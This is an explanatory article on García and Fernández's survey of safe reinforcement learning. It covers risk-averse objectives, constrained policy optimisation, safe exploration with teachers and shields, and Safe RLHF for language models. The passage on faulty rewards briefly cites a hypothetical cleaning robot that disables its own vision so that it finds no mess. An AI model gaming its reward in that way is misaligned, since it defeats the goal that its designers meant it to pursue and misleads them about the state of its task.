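# Fernando Fernández and the survey of safe reinforcement learning

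## Fernando Fernández and what the survey means by safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Errors are harmless in a video game, but some can damage a physical robot or bankrupt a company. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit such harm. Javier García and Fernando Fernández defined the field and classified its methods in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which researchers still cite.

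Fernández is a full professor of computer science at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M), where he earned his first degree in 1999 and his doctorate in 2003. He heads the university's Planning and Learning Group, which works mainly on automated task planning, according to UC3M's *Planning and Learning Group* page. His own page, *Fernando Fernández*, lists a postdoctoral fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University from October 2004 to December 2005. In 2006 he and Manuela Veloso published a method that lets an agent reuse policies from earlier tasks, and he and García later built it into one of their two algorithms for safe exploration. He is co-founder and chief scientific officer of Inrobics, a UC3M spin-off. Its robot leads patients through rehabilitation exercises while a 3D sensor tracks their posture, as UC3M reported in *Robotics and artificial intelligence to improve health rehabilitation*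 (2021).

### A helicopter learning to hover

One example illustrates most of the vocabulary. García and Fernández took it from a 2009 competition and used it for experiments in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012). A simulated helicopter has to hover as close as possible to a fixed point while wind pushes it about. The *state* is the helicopter's situation at one moment, described here by twelve numbers: its position, velocity, rate of rotation and orientation, each along three axes. An *action* is a setting of the four controls. After every action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that increases as the helicopter gets closer to its target and is hugely negative if it crashes. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

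One flight, or episode, lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes first. It crashes if it drifts more than 20 metres off position, moves faster than 5 metres per second along any axis, spins faster than two turns per second, or ends up more than 30 degrees away from its target orientation. García and Fernández call such an outcome an *error state*, a term they take from the computer scientists Geibel and Wysotzki. An error state ends the episode with damage to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. A flight that lasts all 6,000 steps ends in a non-error state.

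States, actions, rewards and the transition function (which gives the next state, or with wind the odds of each possible next state) together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. What the agent tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and one five hundred steps ahead for less than 1 per cent. Because the wind varies, the same policy earns a different return on each flight, so the usual objective is the *expected return*, the average over all possible flights under that policy. García and Fernández call this objective risk-neutral because it does not account for how widely the returns scatter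 around their average, so a policy can have an excellent average and still wreck the helicopter on one flight in a hundred.

The agent starts out not knowing which actions are good, so it has to explore by trying some that do not look best at the moment. In a common exploration method, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best action known so far the rest of the time. With ε at one in ten, the agent makes about 600 random control settings in a 6,000-step flight, sometimes several in a row. Even with ε at one in a thousand, only about one flight in four hundred has none. A single random setting may do no harm, but early in training the "best action known so far" is little better than a guess, and ε-greedy has no mechanism for steering the helicopter back once it starts to tip. García and Fernández warn that ε-greedy can lead to constant crashes.

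Even with a lower ε, an agent without outside information can discover that a tilt of more than 30 degrees is fatal only by tilting that far and crashing. A simulator starts the next episode with an intact helicopter, but a real helicopter cannot recover from a crash on its own. García and Fernández conclude that no agent can entirely avoid disaster in a high-risk environment without some knowledge from an outside source, such as a teacher.

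### The definition

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure "reasonable system performance", to "respect safety constraints during the learning and/or deployment processes", or both. The definition therefore covers problems where either or both goals matter, at either or both stages.

The part of the definition about timing matters most. A method counts as safe if it protects the helicopter while it learns, if it produces a finished policy that flies safely, or if it does both, and a method can do well at one and badly at the other. In their 2012 experiments, García and Fernández ran a method by Geibel and Wysotzki in which the agent learns from crashes to estimate how likely each state is to end in one. The estimate was good enough for the agent to choose less dangerous actions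 only at around episode 3,000, after which crashes fell considerably. This counts as safe reinforcement learning because it produces a more careful pilot, but it is useless for training the only helicopter one owns. García and Fernández observe in the survey that most methods which change the objective aim at a safe policy at the end, and that anyone with only that aim need not worry much, for safety's sake, about how the agent explores.

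The survey's term for what to protect, "reasonable system performance", is equally broad. García and Fernández say that risk in this literature is not necessarily physical. Some of the work in the survey, for example, concerns investment portfolios, where the danger is a large loss.

The definition works better as a description of a research area than as a test for membership, for two reasons. First, it attaches the need for safety to the *problem* rather than the method, so read literally it includes any learner used on a dangerous task, even one that does nothing about the danger. In practice, the survey applies a stricter test to work on exploration. It includes methods that people tried in risky settings and that reduced or prevented bad outcomes there, even if their inventors did not have safety in mind. Second, the definition refers to maximising expected return, but a good part of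 the survey covers methods that maximise something else, such as the worst return a policy might produce. Taken strictly, the definition excludes these methods, although they clearly belong in the field.

That area was still fairly small. García and Fernández submitted the 44-page survey in December 2013, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in August 2015. Most of the methods it covers learn without building a model of their surroundings, and few handle problems like the helicopter's, in which both states and actions vary continuously.

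### From three groups to two branches

García and Fernández used an earlier form of the classification in their 2012 paper, where they sorted previous work into three groups. The first group defined risk by the variance of the return or its worst outcomes, and the second defined it by error states. The third used teachers to give the agent a starting point, to provide demonstrations from which it could derive a policy, or to guide it while it explored. García and Fernández noted that nobody in the third group had explicitly defined risk. This hints at a problem with the scheme, which sorts some work by what counts as danger and other work by where help comes from.

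By 2015 they were classifying every method by which part of the learning process it changes. Methods in one branch change the objective, which the survey calls the optimization criterion. Instead of the expected return, the agent might maximise the worst return, the return minus a penalty for risk, or the expected return subject to limits on some other quantity. Methods in the other branch keep the objective and change exploration. The designer either brings in outside knowledge, which covers all three uses of a teacher from the older scheme, or uses a measure of risk to guide the agent's choice of actions.

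Work on the variance of the return all moved into the branch that changes the objective, and work with teachers became most of the exploration branch. García and Fernández split the group built on error states. Geibel and Wysotzki add the probability of reaching an error state to what the agent optimises, so they went to the objective branch. Hans and colleagues, who had shared a group with them in 2012, treat a step as fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and their agent explores with the help of a separate safety policy, so they were placed under teacher advice. The newer scheme sorts by mechanism, so it separates two methods with closely related ideas of danger. This is probably more useful for someone building a system, but it makes it harder to see which researchers agree about what risk is.

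The boundary between the branches is also blurry, as the survey acknowledges. An agent with a different objective values its actions differently and so explores differently, which means every change to the objective also changes exploration. By convention, the survey places a method in the exploration branch only if its objective is unchanged. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still presents the same two branches before turning to expected return subject to constraints, the part of the field that has grown most since the earlier survey.

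### A reward taken as given

In both branches, the reward function is given as part of the Markov decision process, and the definition doesn't require it to be a good one. If the designer of the helicopter types in the wrong coordinates and sets the target point just above a crowded pavement, the agent may learn without a single crash and then hover precisely over people's heads. By the survey's definition nothing has gone wrong, because the agent has maximised expected return and avoided every error state on the list.

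Modifying the optimality criterion does not correct a reward function that sets the wrong goal, though the phrase can suggest that it does. A designer who switches from the average return to the worst return still adds up the same rewards, so the goal is still wrong.

The definition also mentions safety constraints, and "stay away from people" could be one. But the designer has to think of that constraint and write it down, and the designer already failed to do this with the reward. Some work in the survey lets a person give rewards during training, for instance by pressing a button when a robot misbehaves. García and Fernández discuss this as a form of teacher advice, not as a way to repair a faulty reward.

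Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) drew this line explicitly in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a year after the survey appeared. They define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and they sort accidents by cause. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning leads to harm, or may have a correct objective that is impractical to check often. The objective may also be right but the learning go wrong, because of poor data or too weak a model, and they place safe exploration in this third group. In their running example of an office-cleaning robot, the robot has a faulty reward if it disables its own vision so that it finds no mess, and an exploration problem if it sticks a wet mop into an electrical outlet to see what happens.

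Amodei and colleagues cite the survey twice in their section on safe exploration. They call the topic arguably the most studied of their five problems, and refer readers to García and Fernández and one other review instead of going through the literature themselves. They then cite the survey for methods that change the objective, with the caveat that nobody had yet tested these with deep neural networks. So they place both of the survey's branches under accidents that happen even though the reward is right, which fits the survey's definition, since it leaves out wrong rewards.

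They also explain why engineers cannot always prevent danger with fixed rules. An engineer can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, which works well when only a few things can go wrong and all of them are known in advance. They think a list of every possible failure is unlikely to be feasible for an agent that runs a power grid. A designer who tries to write down every constraint faces the same difficulty. Amodei and colleagues make nearly the same point about rewards, where penalising each possible kind of side effect in advance may not be practical either. The two problems are separate, but both get worse as the environment gets bigger.

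### Fernández on robots, simulators and damage

In the survey's conclusion, García and Fernández argue that robots need algorithms that can learn on the robot itself, because what an agent learns in simulation often fails to carry over to a real machine. They add that heavy optimisation makes this worse, because the agent comes to exploit whatever the simulator simplifies. A helicopter can crash in a simulator without harm, but damage matters when it learns on the real machine. The practical benefits they name for safe reinforcement learning are less damage and a longer working life for the robot. Their 2012 paper lists real environments as future work.

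Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since tested a method for safe exploration on robotic hardware as well as in simulation, in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They still describe safe exploration as a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world.

Outside his papers, Fernández talks mostly about what the technology can do for patients. Accepting a national computing prize on behalf of Inrobics in October 2025, he said that the company works to ensure that artificial intelligence always has a positive impact on people's lives. He explained that classical task planning guides the company's robots and machine learning adapts them to individual users, but he did not mention reinforcement learning or exploration. Fundación BBVA's press release on the event (2025) quotes him on children with cerebral palsy and adults with spinal cord injuries,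 and reports that other speakers raised dangers including disinformation, bias and threats to privacy. Fernández appears to have made no public statement about advanced AI or its governance.

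## Changing what the agent maximises

The survey's main alternatives to maximising expected return are maximising the worst-case return, balancing return against risk, and maximising expected return within limits. Each criterion is based on a different idea of danger, and none of these ideas fits every task.

### The worst case

Under the worst-case criterion, the best policy is the one whose unluckiest episode turns out least badly:

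max over π of [ min over w of E(R | π, w) ]

Here π is a policy, R is the return, E is an average, and w is a sequence of states and actions that can occur under π. Heger (1994) drew the field's attention to this criterion in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, and García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example of two policies. Policy π has an average return of 311 + 2γ and policy μ has 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises the average chooses π. But the worst return under π is 44 + 2γ, while the worst under μ equals its average of 310 + 2γ. Choosing μ therefore lowers the agent's average return by 1 and raises its worst return by 266.

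Heger's learning rule, Q̂-learning, is a small change to a standard method called Q-learning. In Q-learning the agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and moves it part of the way towards every new result, so good and bad luck average out. In Q̂-learning the estimate can only fall:

Q̂(s, a) ← min[ Q̂(s, a), r + γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. One terrible result therefore permanently fixes an action's value, however rare that result is.

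Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a simulated walk beside a cliff, where a random slip can send the agent over the edge. When the agent always took the action it rated best, it learned to jump off the cliff from its starting square. In the worst case every route ended in a fall, and walking first only added to the penalty. Gaskett said such pessimism did more harm than good and proposed a compromise that mixes the best and worst values of the next state. With equal weights the agent was still about as pessimistic, although it sometimes reached the goal. Heger had suggested softening the criterion in another way, by ignoring outcomes less likely than some chosen probability.

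The survey also covers a version in which the unknown is the model of the environment and not the agent's luck. The agent has a set P of models that could be true, and it maximises its expected return under the least favourable one:

max over π of [ min over p in P of E(R | π, p) ]

This approach suits an engineer who has estimated the helicopter's response to wind using noisy data from a few flights. The agent's caution depends on how many models the engineer puts in the set.

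### Balancing return and risk

Risk-sensitive criteria have a parameter, β, that sets how much risk matters. The best-studied version passes the return through an exponential function before averaging, and then converts the result back:

(1/β) · log E(exp(βR)) ≈ E(R) + (β/2) · Var(R)

Var(R) is the variance of the return, and the approximation holds for small β. When β is negative, low returns dominate the average.

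Suppose one policy always returns 10 and another returns 0 or 22 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected return, 11. With β = −0.1, exp(βR) is 1 for a return of 0 and about 0.11 for a return of 22, which average to about 0.555. The logarithm of that is about −0.588, and dividing by −0.1 gives the gamble a value of about 5.9, so the agent takes the sure 10. With β = −0.01, the gamble is worth about 10.4, and the agent takes it.

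The other version subtracts a measure of risk directly:

E(R) − β · risk

If the measure is the variance, which is 121 for this gamble, the agent chooses the guaranteed 10 when β exceeds 1/121, or about 0.008.

The sign of β in the survey is confusing because a positive β is risk-averse in the general definition, while a negative β is risk-averse in the exponential formula. The weighted sum subtracts β times the risk, so a larger β means more caution, but the exponential form adds the variance, so β has to be negative to penalise it. A designer who moves a β from one formula to the other without changing its sign makes a cautious agent risk-seeking. For example, β = +0.1 in the exponential form values the gamble at about 16.1.

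Both versions have practical problems. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, observed that there was no obvious way to learn with the exponential form without a model of the environment. García and Fernández largely agreed in 2015, though they noted that Borkar had derived such a method for finite problems. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends Q-learning with the exponential form to tasks without discounting. Risk aversion must be mild enough in such tasks, or a policy's value can become infinitely bad even when its expected return is finite.

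A more basic flaw of variance is that it penalises unexpectedly high returns as much as unexpectedly low ones. It can also understate very rare, very severe disasters. Finding the policy with the best mean minus variance is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

### A grid where both measures fail

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, objected to measuring danger by the return. In a chemical plant, for example, the return is the yield, and they thought it inappropriate to express an explosion in the same units, especially when it could kill people.

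Their test is a six-by-six grid. The eleven squares along the left and bottom edges are error states. One goal is in the far corner, and the other is right beside the error states. The agent moves one square at a time, but on 21 per cent of its moves it slips in one of the other three directions. It earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.9. Entering an error state ends the episode but carries no other penalty.

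The worst-case criterion cannot rank policies on this grid. Under any policy, enough slips can take the agent into an error state, so the worst return is always 0. Variance does not help either. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals. This makes sense, because an agent that nearly always fails earns nearly the same return every time.

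They measured risk instead as the probability of ending in an error state:

ρ(s) = P(the episode reaches an error state, starting from s and following π)

The agent learns this number much as it learns the expected return, by counting 1 when an episode ends in an error and 0 when it doesn't. García and Fernández give the formula with the discount factor γ, but Geibel and Wysotzki define risk without discounting. With a discount, the sum is no longer a probability. At γ = 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen twenty steps ahead would count as a risk of about 12 per cent.

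The survey lists this method under weighted sums, but Geibel and Wysotzki use the weighted sum to solve a constrained problem, which is to maximise the expected return while keeping the risk ρ below a threshold. The agent maximises ξ times the expected return, minus the risk. It starts with ξ at zero, which gives the safest policy it can find, and raises ξ until the risk in some state passes the threshold. If return and risk use the same discount, this is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state, which the algorithm finds from the threshold the designer sets.

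With a threshold of 13 per cent, the safest policy kept all 25 squares outside the error states below the threshold and had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest expected return reached 0.46 but put two squares over the threshold. The algorithm produced a policy between these two that also kept all 25 squares below the threshold.

Geibel and Wysotzki also simulated a tank that feeds a distillation column. The inflow varies at random, and the controller should keep the outflow near 0.8 without letting the tank get too full or too empty. A controller that always chooses 0.8 has a perfect return and no variance, no matter how often the level goes out of bounds. They tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, which weights disappointing results more heavily than pleasant ones, and found that changing its risk parameter made no difference.

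Geibel and Wysotzki's method did fairly well against an earlier, mostly analytical solution. With a 20 per cent chance of error allowed, their controller's average squared deviation from the ideal outflow was 0.0076 when it could use the tank level, compared with 0.0123 for the earlier solution. But the earlier solution fixed all its actions in advance. When their controller had to do the same, it was slightly better at 20 per cent (0.0104 against 0.0123) and worse at 10 per cent (0.0622 against 0.0484).

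The drawback, as the helicopter experiments showed, is that the agent has to reach error states repeatedly before it can estimate how likely they are.

### Limits on return, variance and getting stuck

The constrained criterion keeps the expected return as the objective and restricts which policies the agent may choose:

max over π of E(R), subject to hᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every constraint i

In the survey, hᵢ is some function related to the return and αᵢ is its threshold. One option is to require a minimum expected return, which suits someone who already has a decent policy and wants to improve it without falling below that level. Another is to limit the variance of the return, which has the weaknesses of variance as a measure of danger.

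Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, limit the chance that the agent can't return home. Most exploration methods assume that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other, which is false for anything that can break or get stuck. They call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random moment, it can return home with probability at least δ. One return policy has to achieve this across all the environments the agent thinks possible. For example, the way back might be up on one possible map and left on another, with both maps equally likely. A way back certainly exists, but an agent that doesn't know which map is true may not find it.

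Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is also NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter constraint that can be checked efficiently. It first finds the best policy for getting back, penalising moves with uncertain outcomes. It then explores as much as it can while keeping the estimated chance of return above δ. Because this estimate is conservative, the agent rejects some trips that would have been safe.

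They tested this on a simulated rover crossing two square kilometres of real Martian terrain, where it could go down steep slopes but not back up. They measured exploration by how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater, so the rover learned more than twice as much even under the strictest requirement. It learned still more under the looser limit of 0.70, but that limit allows a 30% chance of being stranded, a risk few Mars rover operators would accept.

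### Three objections and a separate cost

García and Fernández raise three objections to the constrained criterion. The threshold is hard to choose and can easily be too loose or too strict. The criterion does not prevent fatal outcomes in the short term. It also ties risk to the return or its variance, which does not suit most dangerous tasks.

The complaint about return and variance doesn't apply when the designer limits a separate quantity, such as the number of crashes. Some of the work in the survey takes this approach. Moldovan and Abbeel limit the chance of getting stuck, and Abe and colleagues built a system for New York State's tax department that had to respect legal, business and resource constraints.

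The threshold is also easier to choose if the cost has a natural unit. An engineer can justify "at most one crash in a thousand flights" more easily than a minimum return of 350. The objection about short-term harm still holds, because a limit on average cost permits some crashes and an untrained agent does not yet know which actions cause them.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues tried to make the limit hold during training as well. They cite the survey as an overview of the field and use a standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, in which each cost has its own function and its own limit d. Their algorithm, CPO, improves a neural network in small steps. At each step, it considers policies that are close to the current one and that it predicts will respect the limit, and looks for the one with the highest estimated return. If a step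 breaks the limit, the next step aims only to reduce the cost.

The guarantee is approximate. After an update, the expected cost can exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is now the permitted size of the step and ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one action. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, this comes to about 1,400 times ε. A bound that loose is little comfort to the owner of a real helicopter, so the experiments matter more.

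In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a zone narrower than the circle. Achiam and colleagues tried a fixed penalty for leaving the zone. With a four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 produced policies that spent far too much time outside the zone, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never earned any reward. They also tried a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty when time outside the zone is over a set limit and lowers it when the time is under. This method usually ended within the limit, but time outside the zone jumped around the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the penalty had not yet risen enough. CPO stayed close to the limit through most of training.

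That advantage did not hold on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing agents under constraints, with 18 main environments whose layout changes every episode. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the tasks and report that CPO performed poorly on them compared with Lagrangian methods. They call this surprising, and they had no reason to look for it, since Achiam had led the work on CPO. They recommend scoring agents on their average cost throughout training as well as on the final policy. This measures short-term harm, though it doesn't prevent it.

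Ray and colleagues argue that constraints on a separate cost should become the standard way to specify safety. They reject the limits on the return or its variance that García and Fernández described, because these mix how well the agent does its task with how safely it does it. They also reject reversibility as a general rule, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. They take seriously the criticism that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, but reply that an agent can learn costs from human judgements and that a cost such as the one for hitting a person should carry over from one task to the next.

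Researchers are still trying to keep the agent within its limit during training. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) presents C-TRPO, which changes how the distance between policies is measured so that the algorithm searches only safe ones at each step. In theory this guarantees that the limit holds throughout training, but C-TRPO still needs a recovery step for when the current policy is unsafe, according to *CSPO* (2026), which presents a newer algorithm for the same problem. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the update rule of CPO, which appeared in 2017.

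### The same limit in language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained language models under a constraint on a separate cost. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a clear, complete answer to a request for help with a murder is helpful but harmful.

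Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, with a cost above zero meaning harmful. Then they used a Lagrangian method to maximise reward under a limit on cost. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds, and human evaluators rated the result significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original.

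Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. If nine answers score −1 and one scores +5, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is seriously harmful. García and Fernández's objection about short-term harm applies here. The trouble with thresholds also applies, because the cost model's scores have no natural unit. Dai and colleagues can make the limit stricter by adding a constant d to the average cost, but they have to tune d.

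Later work has concentrated on the weakness of limiting only the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes HC-RLHF, which provides one with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs and not just its mean. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the Lagrangian method and extends it to models that also take images.

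Researchers agree less on how to enforce the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which had proved very sensitive in Achiam and colleagues' experiments with robots. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model produces its answer.

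## Changing how the agent explores

Methods in the survey's second branch change which actions the agent tries, to protect it while it is still learning. The argument for them concerns what an agent can find out by itself.

### Why safe exploration needs outside knowledge

García and Fernández conclude that an agent can't avoid every disaster without outside knowledge, for two reasons. An uninformed agent can recognise a dangerous state only by visiting it, as with the helicopter's fatal tilt. Some of these visits are also irreversible, because they cause damage or trap the agent where it can never reach the best policy.

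An agent could avoid every trap by luck, so the conclusion has to be about guarantees. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which without committing to one, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), points out that trial and error works only if we assume that catastrophe is impossible.

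The first premise is the weaker one, because an agent can sometimes generalise from a near miss. An agent flying a helicopter that wobbles badly at 20 degrees might infer that 30 degrees is worse. Plaut and colleagues leave this kind of learning to future work, giving the example of someone who takes more care with food after serious but non-fatal food poisoning. But the inference is sound only if danger increases gradually, and the designer has to supply that assumption, since an agent may get no warning before a cliff edge.

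The argument holds if assumptions of this kind count as outside knowledge, but it is little help in building a method. For that, designers need to know how much knowledge the method requires in advance and who can provide it.

### What designers supply in advance

Several later methods promise safety while the agent learns, and at first they look like counterexamples. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a "safety layer" that corrects each action before the agent takes it. A small neural network predicts how an action will change some measured quantity, such as a position or a temperature:

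c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

Here c(s) is the quantity's present value, c(s′) is its value one step later, a is the action, and g(s) is the network's estimate of how strongly the action affects the quantity. If the predicted value is over the limit, the layer substitutes the closest action that keeps it within the limit. Suppose a ball is at 0.85 and must not go above 0.9, and g is 0.1. A speed of 1 would take the ball to 0.95, so the layer cuts the speed to 0.5.

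Dalal and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks, in which an agent steers a ball or a spaceship between walls. They ran a test episode after every training episode. Across ten training runs per task, the agent with the safety layer never broke a limit in these tests. Agents that instead lost reward for going near the walls often broke the limits, however wide the penalty zone was.

The agent had a good deal of help, though. Dalal and colleagues chose which quantities to watch and set the limits. They also trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ended early if the agent broke a limit, and any crashes in this phase weren't counted. They argue that operators of a real plant often have such data already, and that a cautious backup controller takes over before anything breaks. But that is outside knowledge too, and they acknowledge that an agent with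 a random policy and no prior knowledge can't ensure safety early in training. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so to allow for inertia, they had it start correcting the ball a tenth of the box's width from the wall.

A *shield* can look further ahead. It permits an action only if the agent would then have a high enough chance of staying safe for a set number of steps. Calculating this chance normally requires the exact probability of every transition. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) needs only a list of the safe states and a map of which states can follow which. It estimates the probabilities while the agent explores and updates the shield as the estimates improve.

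Early on, these estimates are wide ranges. Suppose an action has between a 10 and a 30 per cent chance of leading to an unsafe state, and the designer accepts a risk of up to 20 per cent. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The cautious shield may block so much that the agent never collects the data needed to relax it. The optimistic shield may allow the accidents it is meant to prevent.

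Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove a stronger guarantee for their algorithm, SOOPER, which keeps the agent's expected cost within a budget in every training episode, with high probability. SOOPER needs a backup policy that is already safe, known bounds on how sharply the environment can change from one state to the next, and a model with reliable error estimates. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the backup policy. If the total reaches the budget, the backup policy takes over immediately. Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER beat other methods on safety and performance in simulation, and they also ran it on real hardware.

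Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor instead of advance knowledge of its environment. The agent asks the mentor what to do whenever its state is too far from those in which it has already had relevant advice. They prove that, over a long enough run, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor on average and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

That share can fall very slowly. In a run of T steps with n numbers describing each state, the bound on the number of questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The helicopter's state has twelve numbers, so the exponent is 25/26, and the bound on the share of steps with a question halves only when the run gets about 67 million times longer. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

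### Starting values and demonstrations

The simplest way to supply knowledge is to give the agent a better starting point. In one method that García and Fernández describe, a person demonstrates a task and the agent uses the recordings to form its first estimates of how good each action is. Martín H. and de Lope, who won the 2009 helicopter competition, started an evolutionary algorithm from neural networks that copied teachers that didn't crash. They allowed only slight changes in each generation. In simple grid worlds, agents with good starting values ran into obstacles much less often.

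The protection weakens as soon as the agent explores beyond the knowledge it was given. It will reach states it has no information about, and the method does not make it more cautious there. Starting values are easy to enter in a table but may be difficult or impossible to build into a more complex representation. If the designer takes them from an agent that learned a similar task, that agent had to learn safely first.

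Demonstrations can also replace exploration entirely. Abbeel and Ng recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, used the recordings to build a model of how the helicopter responds, and computed a policy inside the model before trying it on the real machine. The resulting policy can be better than the teacher's, because the agent learns how the helicopter behaves and then looks for the best way to fly it. But the model is reliable only for situations that the recorded flights covered. If the teacher never recovered from a steep tilt, the recordings contain little evidence about how to do so, even though a gust of wind can tilt the helicopter that far.

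### Asking, interrupting and mixing

A teacher who is available during training can help in states that nobody foresaw, if someone notices when help is needed. In Clouse's 1997 method, the learner decides when it needs help by comparing its estimates for the best and worst actions in the current state. It asks for help if they are nearly the same.

This test works badly in mazes. Suppose reaching the exit earns 1, γ is 0.99 and the exit is ten moves away. The right move is worth about 0.914. A wrong move adds two moves to the route, so it is worth about 0.895. Because these values are so close, even an agent that knows the maze perfectly will ask for help. The test mostly detects whether the choice matters, not whether the agent knows the right move. More dangerously, an agent with badly wrong estimates may see a large gap between them and not ask.

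The agent built by Geramifard and colleagues checks each planned action for danger and takes a teacher's action if its own looks unsafe, but someone has to list the forbidden states and supply at least part of a model. García and Fernández's own algorithms, PI-SRL and PR-SRL, turn to the teacher in unfamiliar states.

The teacher can also decide when to step in. In a system by Vidal and colleagues, a person watches a robot and presses a joystick button when it does something wrong, then steers it to a suitable place to continue. The agent doesn't need a way to tell what it doesn't know, but the person has to watch constantly. García and Fernández also object that people are inconsistent. The same teacher may interrupt in one situation and do nothing in a very similar one, or change their mind halfway through training about what is risky.

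Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, are more positive about interruption. They point out that a person who can override any action guarantees zero violations if they always provide the right action. Such human oversight is impractical in complex environments, and a program that replaces the person must itself be reliable.

Rosenstein and Barto let the agent and the teacher share control:

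a = k · aᴱ + (1 − k) · aᵀ

Here aᵀ is the teacher's action, aᴱ is the agent's action plus random noise for exploration, and k lies between 0 and 1. At k = 1 the agent acts alone, and at k = 0 the teacher does. Either of them can change k, so the formula covers both the agent asking for help and the teacher interrupting. It also reduces the noise when the teacher has more control.

However, the average of two good actions can be a bad one. If a tree is straight ahead and the teacher steers 30 degrees left while the agent steers 30 degrees right, mixing them with k = 0.5 sends the vehicle into the tree. Mixing is safest when the teacher and agent choose similar actions, but the agent needs the teacher least in those cases.

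### Steering by a measure of risk

Other methods have no teacher and direct exploration with a measure of risk that the agent learns as it goes. Gehring and Precup, in 2013, used *controllability*, which is low for actions with unpredictable results. After each action, the agent calculates the error δ, the difference between the value it expected and its new estimate after seeing the result. It then updates the controllability C:

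C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − α′ · (|δ| + C(s, a))

The step size α′ sets how fast C changes. If C is −2, the error is 6 and α′ is 0.1, C becomes −2 − 0.1 × (6 − 2) = −2.4. Over time C settles near the negative of the average error size, so a C closer to zero means more predictable results.

The agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w · C(s, a), where Q is its usual estimate of the action's value and w sets how much predictability counts. With w at 0.5, an action with a Q of 10 and a C of −2.4 scores 8.8, so the agent would prefer one with a Q of 9.5 and a C of −0.5, which scores 9.25. García and Fernández report that this method worked on the helicopter task.

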